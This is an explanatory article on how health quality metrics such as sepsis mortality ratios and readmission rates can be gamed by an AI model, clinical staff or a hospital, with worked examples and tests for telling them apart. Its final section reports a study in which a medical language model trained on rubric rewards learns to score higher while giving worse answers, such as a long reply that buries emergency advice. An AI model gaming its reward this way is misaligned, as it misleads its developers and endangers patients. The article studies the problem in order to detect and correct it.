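# Who is gaming the health quality metric: the model, the staff or the institution

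## How health quality is measured and where AI enters

A quality metric is a number that people use to judge health care, such as the share of patients who get a drug on time, the share who return to hospital within a month, or the number of deaths compared with the number a statistical model predicted. Insurers and governments base payments on these metrics, agencies publish them, and hospital managers use them in planning. When money or reputation depends on a metric, there is an incentive for gaming, which means adapting to the metric so that it improves without the improvement in care it is meant to reflect. Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients will deteriorate, to give staff feedback on their performance, and to prepare the records from which the metrics are calculated. If a score improves after such software is introduced but patients are no better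 off, the cause may lie with the model (the trained program), the staff or the institution. Identifying the cause starts with understanding how the metric is produced.

### Types of quality metric

The standard classification of health quality metrics comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes its three types. Structural metrics describe what a hospital has, such as its ratio of staff to patients. Process metrics describe what staff do, and outcome metrics describe what happens to patients. Most of the metrics agencies publish are process metrics.

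SEP-1, an American process metric for sepsis, counts how often staff complete a fixed set of steps. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. For a patient in septic shock, the most severe form, the steps include drugs to raise blood pressure and a documented second check of the circulation within six hours. The notice for the Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) addressed hospitals in both the federal reporting and pay-for-performance programmes. A hospital can score well on SEP-1 by completing steps that didn't help a given patient. Critics also worry that the metric encourages needless broad-spectrum antibiotics and too much fluid.

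Deaths seem closer to what anyone cares about. But a hospital that takes the sickest patients will lose more of them however good its care, so statisticians apply risk adjustment: they correct the outcome for how sick the records show the patients to have been. They fit a model to the records of many hospitals, use it to give each patient a probability of dying, and add up the probabilities. The sum is the number of expected deaths. The observed-to-expected ratio is then

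ratio = D / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where D is the number of patients who died and pᵢ is the predicted probability of death for patient i. A ratio below 1 counts as good.

England publishes a ratio of this kind for its hospital trusts, the bodies that run its public hospitals. NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers deaths in hospital and within 30 days of discharge. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it covered about 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths at 118 trusts. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected, eight had fewer, and 99 were within the expected range. NHS Digital warns that the indicator "is not a measure of quality of care" and compares a high value to a smoke alarm that should prompt investigation. It adds that a normal or low value does not prove that care is good.

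Their caution comes largely from the records. Hospital coders translate doctors' notes into standard diagnosis codes. The English calculation of expected deaths uses up to 19 secondary diagnoses per patient, which are conditions other than the main reason for admission. NHS Digital's *SHMI depth of coding contextual indicators* (2026) gives each trust's average number of secondary diagnosis codes, because a high average may reflect sicker patients or only different coding habits.

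All these metrics are proxies, meaning they stand in for a goal that is hard to measure directly. The goal is for patients to fare better than they would have under worse care, but nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under care they did not get.

*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared billing codes with physicians' reviews of 10,334 patient charts from ten German hospitals. The codes identified only 34% of the patients with severe sepsis, ranging from 11% at one hospital to 59% at another. Hospitals' risk-adjusted sepsis mortality calculated from codes alone had almost no correlation with the same figure calculated from charts (0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers identified sepsis patients from the charts and took only the risk factors from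 the codes. In these hospitals, then, the error came mostly from which patients were counted as septic, and much less from how thoroughly coders recorded their other illnesses. Ten hospitals is a small sample, however, and German hospitals often earned nothing extra for coding sepsis. The recording of other illnesses might distort the results more where it affects payment.

In the United States, a good deal of money depends on hospital quality metrics. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), the agency withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes all of it according to performance. Hospitals in the worst quarter for hospital-acquired conditions lose 1% of their Medicare payments. Those with excess readmissions also lose money,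 and readmissions after sepsis will count towards that penalty from fiscal year 2030. The public can look up many of the same metrics on a government website, where they also feed into star ratings. In Germany, the top authority on hospital quality was considering compulsory sepsis indicators when Schwarzkopf's team wrote.

Managers use metrics to decide what to fix. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (Vossler, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital in which large language models read patient charts for avoidable causes of long stays and readmissions. The team realised only after repeated discussion that its clinicians wanted patients to move efficiently from one step of care to the next, and that length of stay was an imperfect proxy for this.

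### Goodhart's law and three feedback loops

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for the purpose of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in a 1997 paper on the auditing of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A metric tracks a goal under the conditions in which people first compared the two. Once people have a reason to improve the metric, they will find ways to do so without advancing the goal, some of which cost less than improving care.

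Goodhart's law applies only where there is a feedback loop, meaning that a score returns to a party and changes what that party does. A hospital that uses AI may have three such loops.

Developers train a model on past patient records, each with a label such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis", by adjusting the model's internal numbers to raise a score for agreement with the labels. The hospital's mortality ratio isn't used in training unless somebody builds it in. One current prediction system, from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health, searches electronic records for early signs of sepsis and alerts doctors. The trade magazine 24x7 reported the system's approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and an 18% reduction in sepsis mortality, based on data from dozens of hospitals. MedCity News (2026) named Cleveland Clinic and the Johns Hopkins hospitals among the system's users.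 Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced a ten-fold drop in false alerts and a 46% increase in identified cases. These figures come from the system's developers and customers, and independent evidence on medical AI is often limited. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies, only 5% of which used real patient data.

Showing clinicians a score or target on a screen can create a feedback loop, because they may respond by treating patients differently or by changing what they write in the record. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis programme built around such screens at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. A model called HERACLES analyses records after patients have left and estimates which of them had sepsis. Dashboards that refresh daily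 turn its output into quality indicators for the wards.

The last loop involves the organisation, which payers pay and the public ranks. AI enters here through coding and reporting. A survey by ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, found that billing was the fastest-growing hospital use of predictive AI. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) reports that this use rose from 36% of hospitals in 2023 to 61% in 2024. Billing here includes tasks such as predicting which claims an insurer will refuse, so the share of hospitals using AI for diagnosis codes may be lower. Medicare pays according to the severity of illness recorded in these codes, and a secondary diagnosis that raises the payment can also raise the patient's expected risk of death.

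Lausanne has all three loops running at once. The programme's staff retrain HERACLES every month on newly labelled cases and deploy a new version only if it scores better than the old one. The wards have their dashboards. The hospital gains income from coding more sepsis, and Despraz and colleagues value the rise in coding from 2022 to 2023 at 250,000 Swiss francs. Among stays that touched a programme ward, the share with a sepsis code rose from 2.62% to 4.48% over the study, while the share that HERACLES flagged stayed at about 9.2%. The hospital was therefore recording more sepsis with no sign that sepsis had become more common. This may well have been an honest correction, because the old codes had missed many real cases. In-hospital deaths among the flagged patients fell from 22.2% to 17.8%, which looks like better care, but the comparison wards treated different kinds of patients and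 the team concedes that it could not properly control for that.

### One ratio, four routes

In the year before it adopts AI, a hypothetical hospital records 1,000 patients with sepsis, of whom 150 die. Risk adjustment gives these patients an average 15% risk of death, so 150 deaths are expected and the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.00. A year after the hospital adopts AI, the ratio is 0.85. Patients are as sick on arrival as they were before, and the hospital could have reached the new ratio in at least four ways.

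In route (a), the model labels as sepsis 250 mildly ill patients whom staff would once have recorded as having an ordinary infection. Ten of them die, the same number as would have died under the old label. The coded record doesn't show that their illness is mild, so the calculation assigns each a 15% risk of death and adds 37.5 expected deaths. The ratio becomes 160/187.5.

In route (b), the arithmetic is the same, but it is the clinicians who start writing "sepsis" in the notes of the same 250 patients, after the hospital puts each team's sepsis score on a screen.

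In route (c), the patients are the same, but the hospital reviews its coding with software that searches the notes for secondary diagnoses that coders left out. The average expected risk rises from 15% to 17.6%, so expected deaths rise to 176 while actual deaths stay at 150.

In route (d) the warnings bring treatment forward, and 22 fewer patients die. The ratio is 128/150.

| Route | Patients counted | Deaths counted | Expected deaths | Ratio | Deaths avoided |
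|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 1.00 | – |
| (a) Model adds mild cases | 1,250 | 160 | 187.5 | 0.85 | 0 |
| (b) Clinicians add mild cases | 1,250 | 160 | 187.5 | 0.85 | 0 |
| (c) Coding review raises expected risk | 1,000 | 150 | 176 | 0.85 | 0 |
| (d) Fewer patients die | 1,000 | 128 | 150 | 0.85 | 22 |

Routes (a) and (b) depend on a gap between recorded risk and real risk. Suppose a hospital with D deaths and E expected deaths adds n patients who die at rate q but are recorded at risk p. The new ratio is (D + nq)/(E + np), which is lower than the old ratio whenever q/p is. Here q is 4% and p is 15%. If the new patients had been recorded at their true risk of 4%, they would have added ten expected deaths and ten real ones, and the ratio would have stayed at 1.00.

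A change in recording can also make a trust look worse. Some English trusts have begun to record same-day emergency care in a different dataset, outside the mortality calculation, and NHS Digital warns that this may raise a trust's ratio. The likely reason is that same-day patients seldom die.

Real sepsis data show that the first three routes are more than arithmetic possibilities. In the German charts, 27.8% of patients with severe sepsis died, compared with 41.9% of those with the code for it, so the patients coders missed were generally less ill. Schwarzkopf and colleagues infer that awareness campaigns, better screening or financial incentives could bring milder cases into the count and make mortality appear to fall. For route (c), Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, compared American discharge codes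 for organ failure with clinical criteria from 2005 to 2013 and concluded that improving documentation was distorting estimates of how severe sepsis had become. Route (d) is also plausible, because it needs deaths to fall by about 15%, less than the 18% reported for the Johns Hopkins system.

A better-designed ratio can narrow some of these routes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has developed a national one, which it listed as still in testing with partner hospitals (CDC, 2026). CDC's *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)* identifies patients from blood cultures, new antibiotic or antifungal treatment and signs of organ failure, regardless of the diagnosis the hospital recorded, and adjusts for blood pressure and laboratory results on admission. Relabelling a mild case would therefore achieve little. But an alert that prompts more cultures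 and antibiotics could still bring extra patients into the count, and the data on patients' other illnesses still come from billing claims, which leaves part of route (c) open.

The invented hospital has only its simple ratio, and its board cannot tell from a figure of 0.85 which of the four routes produced it. The crude death rate is little help, because it is 12.8% under (a), (b) and (d) alike. Under one route, 22 people are alive who would otherwise have died, while under the other three, patients' outcomes are unchanged.

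## What counts as gaming, and how to tell who is doing it

To find out which route the hospital took, its board needs a definition of gaming that applies to programs as well as people, and a way to test the model, the staff and the institution separately. The published definitions come from research on people and organisations, and differ mainly in how much intent they require.

### Three published definitions

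Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, define gaming as making performance on the measured dimension "appear better, when in fact it is not". They separate it from effort substitution, in which people neglect work that nobody measures. Their definition concerns only the result, regardless of intent, so it covers both a clerk who enters a false discharge time and a program that labels mild infections as sepsis.

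Mannion and Braithwaite (2012), in *Unintended consequences of performance measurement in healthcare*, reviewed the English National Health Service's experience with national performance measurement and listed 20 harmful side effects. They define gaming as the "altering of behaviour or reporting in order to obtain strategic advantage", which implies a purpose. A hospital can want an advantage over its neighbours, but a sepsis model gains nothing from a good mortality ratio. The model's behaviour fits this definition only if "in order to" just means that training reinforced the behaviour because it scored well.

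Radnor (2008), in *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated?*, places gaming at the level of the organisation, where people set up formal or informal activities that allow them to meet a target, with unintended consequences for the service. A model can be one of these activities but cannot set them up. The definition fits the sepsis example badly. It would include a hospital that treated sepsis faster by taking nurses from another ward, which Kelman and Friedman would call effort substitution. It might leave out the coding review in route (c), which changed the records and had no obvious effect on the service.

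Other writers make intention an explicit condition of gaming. The typology in *Incentivizing performance in health care* uses "misrepresentation" for the deliberate manipulation of data and "gaming" for the deliberate manipulation of behaviour, such as choosing easier patients. By that definition, a model can game a metric only if models have intentions. A ward whose doctors gradually start to write "sepsis" more readily, without anyone deciding to, isn't gaming either. Yet in both cases the ratio misleads the board as much as if the change were deliberate. Intention is also hard to detect in hospital data, which seldom record why people acted as they did.

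A definition of gaming that requires adaptation makes more sense. A party games a metric when it changes in response to a score and the score improves more than care does. The party doesn't have to intend this, so a model can game a metric through its training. A flattering score that comes from luck doesn't count.

### What gaming is not

Falsification means entering untrue data. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, note that many writers call this cheating and keep the word gaming for creative classification. They count falsification as a form of gaming, which is reasonable because a false entry also makes the score misrepresent the care. But plenty of gaming involves no false entry. Kunneman, Montori and Shah, in *Measurement with a wink*, discuss the reward for getting a diabetic patient's long-term blood sugar below a threshold.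 A clinician can repeat the test until a genuine result happens to fall below it, though the patient is no healthier.

Real improvement can involve as much adaptation to a metric as gaming does. A doctor who sees a poor score and starts giving antibiotics earlier has responded as the metric's designers hoped. The difference is whether care improved along with the score.

If a proxy is badly chosen, the gap exists before anyone responds to the metric. For example, staff who complete every step of SEP-1 in good faith will earn a score that overstates the benefit wherever a step didn't help the patient. If the gap doesn't widen after money depends on the metric, the fault lies with whoever chose the metric.

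A score can also move because the rules for recording data change, even when no hospital is responding to the score. In 2016, new American instructions told coders to put chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) first when a patient had both a COPD flare-up and a chest infection. Coders had previously put first whichever was the main cause of the admission. MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, counted 71,000 more COPD admissions the following year and 50,000 fewer for pneumonia. Reported mortality rose for both diseases, making hospitals look worse at treating each, although mortality for the two combined fell from 14.0% to 13.9%. This was probably because the reclassified patients were at lower risk than typical pneumonia patients but at higher risk than typical COPD patients.

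### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that pressure on a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. They call the party that sets the metric and acts on it the "regulator".

The regressional variant comes from noise. If a metric M equals the goal G plus random error, then choosing the highest values of M means choosing good luck as well as high G. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. Likewise, a hospital that buys a sepsis system because its mortality ratio was unusually poor will probably see the ratio improve even if the system has no effect. In the sepsis example, with 150 expected deaths, chance alone would typically move the ratio by about 0.07 in either direction.

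In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. Giving antibiotics sooner may go with better survival when delays run to hours, but a hospital that pushes the delay towards zero will treat people before anyone knows whether they have an infection. The relationship may fail because it was only an approximation, or because extreme cases follow different rules.

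The causal variant occurs when the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The regulator may also act on the metric directly, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

In the adversarial variant, another actor has different goals. One form is the "cobra effect", named after the story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed the snakes.

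These variants classify mechanisms, and knowing the mechanism doesn't tell us who is responsible. The teacher's altered grades fall under the causal variant if the teacher is the regulator, but under the adversarial one if someone else regulates the teacher. Adversaries can also use any of the other mechanisms. For example, each of the three parties in a hospital can produce regressional error. The Lausanne programme deploys a new version of its model only if it scores better than the old one, so some of each winner's margin may be luck. A clinician who repeats a blood test until the result is good also selects for luck, as does a hospital that tries a system on ten wards and publishes the figures from the best.

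### Cutting one link at a time

Identifying who is gaming the metric requires a different kind of test. A party is gaming it if cutting only that party's link to the score shrinks the gap between the score and the quality of care.

The gap here is the improvement in the score minus whatever part of it better care accounts for. In the sepsis example the ratio improved by 0.15. Better care accounts for none of that under routes (a), (b) and (c), so the gap is 0.15, and for all of it under route (d), so the gap is zero. Write the gap as G(m, s, o), where m, s and o stand for the links of the model, the staff and the organisation, each set to 1 if the link works and 0 if somebody has cut it. Then

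the model is gaming if G(0, 1, 1) < G(1, 1, 1),

and likewise for the staff with G(1, 0, 1) and the organisation with G(1, 1, 0).

Cutting a link leaves the party in place. The staff still treat patients but no longer see their score. The hospital still codes, but its income and ranking no longer depend on the result. The developers still train the model, but on labels that don't come from the score.

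*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a related idea formal by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A mouse that turns right because the cheese is usually on the right is an agent if it turns left after learning that the cheese has moved. The paper's procedure for finding agents is to change how one part of a system works, see which other parts adapt, and infer which parts are making decisions and what they are pursuing. This procedure detects adaptation towards any goal, so a test for gaming must also compare the score with the care patients receive.

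Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that somebody would rewire the heater to cool the room. They don't count the thermostat alone, because it wouldn't change its behaviour. Similarly, they hold that the training process of a model adapts, while the finished model generally does not, because its internal numbers no longer change. Switching off a finished sepsis model can show how much it contributes to a misleading score, but developers have to train it again on different labels to find out whether it came to do so by adapting. Where a hospital retrains its model every month, as Lausanne does, the adaptation continues.

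The timing of a change also matters. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before agents settle on their behaviour, which the agents can adjust to, from changes made afterwards, which they can't. Hiding a score from a ward for one afternoon would reveal very little, because staff would carry on with the habits they had already formed.

An attempt to cut a link can also fail. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a recommendation system that might steer users towards extreme opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other colleagues had earlier proposed that developers reward such a system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But if that model is built from past click data, users' reactions to recommendations still affect the reward, and the system still has an incentive to influence them. A hospital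 could make the same mistake if it kept the mortality ratio out of its model's training but used diagnosis codes that staff wrote with the ratio in mind.

### Practical forms of the test

The easiest way to check a model is to run its current version on charts from the year before the hospital introduced the model. Nobody who wrote those charts had seen the model's output, so if it labels many more patients as septic than the staff did, the excess comes from the model. Physicians would still have to check whether the extra cases were mistakes or sepsis that the staff had missed. Finding no excess is weaker evidence, because staff may since have changed what they write, and the model may respond to the new wording.

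Silent running does the same with live patients, by running the program where nobody sees its output. SCREEN, a large trial of an electronic sepsis alert in Saudi Arabia, used this method. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes the alert as either visible to the treating team or masked (running but hidden). The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, explains that all 45 wards began with two months of masked alerts, and that the alert then went live on five more wards every two months, in random order. In every period but the first and the last, the researchers could therefore compare wards with and without the visible alert, which guards against mistaking a general trend for an effect of the software.

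NEJM Journal Watch reports about 60,000 patients. The alert used a simple rule, at least two of three warning signs, and no trained model. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reported fewer deaths in hospital with the visible alert, and more blood tests and fluids for patients who triggered it. Since the main outcome was death from any cause among all ward patients, nobody could have improved it by relabelling mild cases. This is good evidence that a sepsis alert can produce a real improvement like the one in route (d), but it is weak evidence about any particular AI product.

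To test whether the staff are gaming the metric, the hospital hides the teams' scores but keeps the alerts on. Alerts give doctors information about a patient, while team scores give them a target, so if the hospital switched off both, it couldn't tell which change had affected the doctors' behavior. The scores have to stay hidden for weeks or months, on some wards and not others.

Blinded re-reading of charts measures the gap directly. Physicians apply one definition of sepsis to every chart without knowing its date or the diagnosis the hospital recorded. They should rely on laboratory results and vital signs where possible, because a clinician who writes "sepsis" too freely may also write notes that support the diagnosis.

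Clinical records can show a very different trend from claims, the bills that hospitals send to insurers. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) compared the two for 2009 to 2014. In the claims, sepsis appeared to become more common and much less deadly. In the clinical records, deaths in hospital fell somewhat, but the share of patients who either died or went to a hospice did not change. Some of the apparent gain may have been a change in where people died, which any study of deaths in hospital, including SCREEN, has to consider.

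Outcomes that nobody is scored on provide another check, for as long as no one attaches rewards to them. Medicare's readmission penalties leave out patients kept in hospital "for observation", because they count as outpatients. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* found that such stays doubled for the conditions that carry penalties. They still made up less than 3% of returns to hospital, yet including them halved the apparent fall in readmissions. For the diabetes target, Kunneman and colleagues suggest counting each patient's blood tests.

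### What each route predicts

The checks give different results for each route at the sepsis hospital. The table assumes that the hospital sees the same mix of patients every year. Any ratio in the table is the observed-to-expected ratio that the check would produce.

| Check | (a) Model adds mild cases | (b) Clinicians add mild cases | (c) Coding review raises expected risk | (d) Fewer patients die |
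|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the model on the year before AI | 250 extra cases | No extra cases | No extra cases | No extra cases |
| Run the model silently | 1.00, same deaths | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00, 22 more deaths |
| Hide the teams' scores, keep the alerts | 0.85 | 1.00, same deaths | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Suspend the coding review | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00, same deaths | 0.85 |
| Let blinded physicians decide who had sepsis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
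| Count deaths among all 1,250 patients, mild or severe (160 before AI) | 160 | 160 | 160 | 138 |

Silent running returns the ratio to 1.00 whether the model was mislabelling patients or saving them, so the ratio alone cannot distinguish a useless system from a life-saving one. The test therefore concerns the gap between score and care. Because the system may be saving lives, a hospital should do its silent running before the launch, when no patients yet benefit from the alerts it hides.

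The crude death rate among patients recorded as septic was 12.8% under (a) and (b), where mild cases had joined the group, and also under (d), where fewer patients had died, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The last row includes the 250 mildly ill patients in both years, whatever their label, so that the same group is compared. The death rate is then 12.8% before AI and falls only under (d), to 11.0%.

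Under route (b), the excess cases disappear when the clinicians stop seeing their scores, so the clinicians were gaming the metric, whether or not they knew it.

Route (a) needs one more step because the model never received the mortality ratio, so it can't have adapted to it. It may have adapted to its training labels instead and improved the ratio as a side effect. If developers retrain it on labels from the blinded physicians and the 250 extra cases disappear, the model was exploiting a flawed proxy; if they remain, it is making ordinary mistakes.

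Under route (c), suspending the review shows where the improvement came from, but not why the hospital began the review. The diagnoses the review added may all be true. If the hospital would have bought the software anyway, to give doctors fuller records, the ratio fell because recording changed. A board could check whether managers reviewed all charts or only those that count towards the ratio.

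The test can miss a party that is gaming the metric if another party would produce the same extra cases on its own, because cutting either link alone would not change the gap.

### A score that improved with nobody gaming it

A change in the format of hospital claims once produced something very like route (c) across the United States. In January 2011, most hospitals switched to a new electronic format with room for 25 diagnoses, up from nine or ten. The switch came after the law creating Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program passed in March 2010, and before penalties began in October 2012 for hospitals with too many readmissions after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Risk-adjusted readmissions fell fastest between the law's passage and the first penalties, so hospitals appeared to be preparing for them.

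Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found that 81% of admissions in November 2010 listed nine or ten diagnoses, which was all that would fit. Two months later, once more would fit, 70% listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed, which suggests that coders had not suddenly become keener, since they would then have lengthened the short lists too.

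More diagnoses lower the adjusted rate automatically. Ody and colleagues calculated it for each month as

adjusted rate = overall average rate × (actual rate that month / average predicted risk that month)

so if predicted risk rises while patients and readmissions stay the same, the adjusted rate falls. They computed the risk twice, once from every diagnosis available and once from only the first nine on each claim. The two versions gave practically the same rates until December 2010 and then separated. Using every diagnosis, the yearly decline after the law passed was 1.04 percentage points faster than before it. Using nine, it was 0.54 points faster, or 48% less. Nobody can know exactly what the risk scores would have been under the old format, but hospitals tended to list the most important diagnoses first, which makes nine a fair substitute.

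Ody and colleagues don't believe that hospitals were gaming. The programme takes its risk scores from claims over the previous year and ignores many diagnoses that appear only in the admission itself, so a hospital could not easily have inflated the scores on purpose. The new format also produced the artefact in the rates of small hospitals, which the programme didn't cover and never penalised.

In *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found the same break in nearly 48 million hospital stays. On 1 January 2011 the average number of disease categories per patient jumped by 18.4%. As a check, they looked for a jump in patients' ages on that date and found none. The increase was about 18% for conditions with and without penalties, which is what a neutral change of format should produce.

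They did find some signs of adaptation. The jump was larger at big hospitals, which they say suggests "possible intentionality", though they add that big hospitals may have sicker patients with more to record. A more suspicious pattern appeared after hospitals qualified for federal payments for adopting electronic records. The number of recorded categories per patient rose by 0.195 for penalised conditions and fell slightly for the rest, whereas better record-keeping alone should have raised both. But the index Medicare uses to set payments moved in the opposite direction, so the evidence for gaming is mixed.

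MedPAC accepts that fuller coding explains part of the improvement but maintains that the programme worked. Its main evidence is that the raw readmission rate, which the claims format couldn't distort because it involves no risk adjustment, fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016. MedPAC also argues that admitted patients really were getting sicker. Admissions for pneumonia fell by 21.9% per head between 2010 and 2017, probably because doctors were treating milder cases outside hospital, and fewer heart failure patients were well enough to go home without nursing help. It concedes that it can't say how much of the improvement came from coding.

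Both accounts find that readmissions fell. Ody and colleagues estimate that they fell by 1.35 percentage points more than the earlier trend would have produced over thirty months, but dispute the cause. Relative to their starting rates, readmissions fell just as much for conditions and hospitals that faced no penalty. Either the programme did nothing, or it reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated. The raw rates that MedPAC cites fit either explanation.

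Chance accounts for some of the larger fall in readmissions at penalised hospitals. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2019), a commentary, describes a test in which Joshi and colleagues pretended that the programme had begun three years earlier. Hospitals with high readmission rates also improved after the imaginary start date, because unusually bad figures tend to move back towards the average. With that effect removed, readmissions fell by only about 0.35 percentage points more at penalised hospitals than elsewhere.

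## The model that exploits its training proxy

A model learns from its training score, which is a proxy, like the hospital's own metrics. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high training score in ways that do not serve the goal behind the score. This could explain route (a) in the sepsis example, where the model labelled 250 mildly ill patients as septic. The clearest evidence of how reward hacking develops comes from language models that answer medical questions, because researchers can follow their whole training and then grade their answers by standards that were not used in training.

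### How a rubric becomes a reward

A program can check a model's answer to a math problem against the correct one, but it can't check a reply to a parent whose baby has a fever that way. Developers therefore attach a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, to each training question. The model writes several answers, and a second model, the verifier, decides which criteria each answer meets. A formula turns these decisions into a single number, the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely.

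The usual formula is a weighted sum:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / W

Here m is the number of criteria, wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the verifier marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. W is the sum of the positive weights. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The formula sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

Suppose the rubric for the fever question has one vital criterion, worth 10 points: the answer tells the parent plainly when the baby needs emergency care. Three related criteria, worth 5 points each, are asking the baby's age, asking how high the temperature is and listing warning signs. Three more, also worth 5 each, cover fluids, light clothing and how to use a thermometer, for a total of 40 points. A short answer that meets the vital criterion and the three related ones earns 25/40, or 0.63. A long answer that meets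 all six easy 5-point criteria but never says when to seek emergency care earns 30/40, or 0.75, so training would push the model towards the long answer.

Meeting a criterion earns a fixed reward, however hard it is to meet. A small model often lacks the clinical reasoning needed to decide whether a baby should go to hospital, but it can easily add a reminder about fluids.

Real rubrics are longer, so one vital criterion counts for even less. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of this kind of training, gives the example of a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria whose weights total 233, and the criteria for recognising an emergency account for 59 of that. An answer that failed all of those criteria but met the rest would still score 174/233, or 0.75.

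The team measured this incentive before training anything. They edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. Recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference.

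### A higher score and a worse answer

They then trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading systems. They graded it before and after training on two scales of 0 to 100. Rubric coverage, the figure that published work usually reports, is the score on question-specific checklists of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on whether the answer gets the decision right for the person asking, judged by criteria that practising physicians wrote and the team kept out of training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, which would have looked like progress on its own, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

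Most of the damage came early in training. When the team repeated the training and tested the model at intervals on 300 questions, its appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. An eight-billion-parameter model's score also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5.

One test question is "My baby has a fever." Two physician criteria apply. The first requires enough urgency without alarmism and adds that the emergency referral "should not be overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". The second requires the model to ask for the missing facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both. In another case, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

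Length is an obvious possible explanation for the low appropriateness score, because the trained model wrote about four times as much as the original. When the team halved the length limit and trained again, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. This test is limited because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's. But other versions of the training produced longer answers than the shortened ones and scored better, so length can't be the whole explanation.

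The measured fall in appropriateness may also be partly due to the judge. An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the main scoring, and no physician graded the trained model's answers. A judge from a different company's family of models also scored appropriateness much lower after training (14.4, down from 33.7), while a third, from the same family as the training verifier, found a fall of only 8 points. All three judges found a fall, but its size varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts match physicians' almost as well as physicians' verdicts match each other's (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but the match is clearly worse on criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The fall is probably real, but 28 points is a rough estimate of its size.

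Two judges also compared whole answers without seeing any rubric. Among the medical pairs where they had a stable preference, one chose the original model's answer 66% of the time and the other 94%. The medical training material doesn't seem to be the problem, because appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the team trained the model to imitate sample answers from the same collection, with no reward.

### Regrouping the rubric

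To keep easy criteria from making up for a vital one, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes the weighted sum. It sorts each checklist into two to five groups and awards a group's points only when the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, the vital criterion and the three related ones would form one group worth 25 points, and the three comfort measures would form another worth 15. The short answer would still score 25/40, but the long one would score 15/40 because it fails the first group. For an answer that already meets the three related criteria, saying when to seek emergency care would add 25 points instead of 10.

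The full version also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives the results for the four-billion-parameter model in medicine.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
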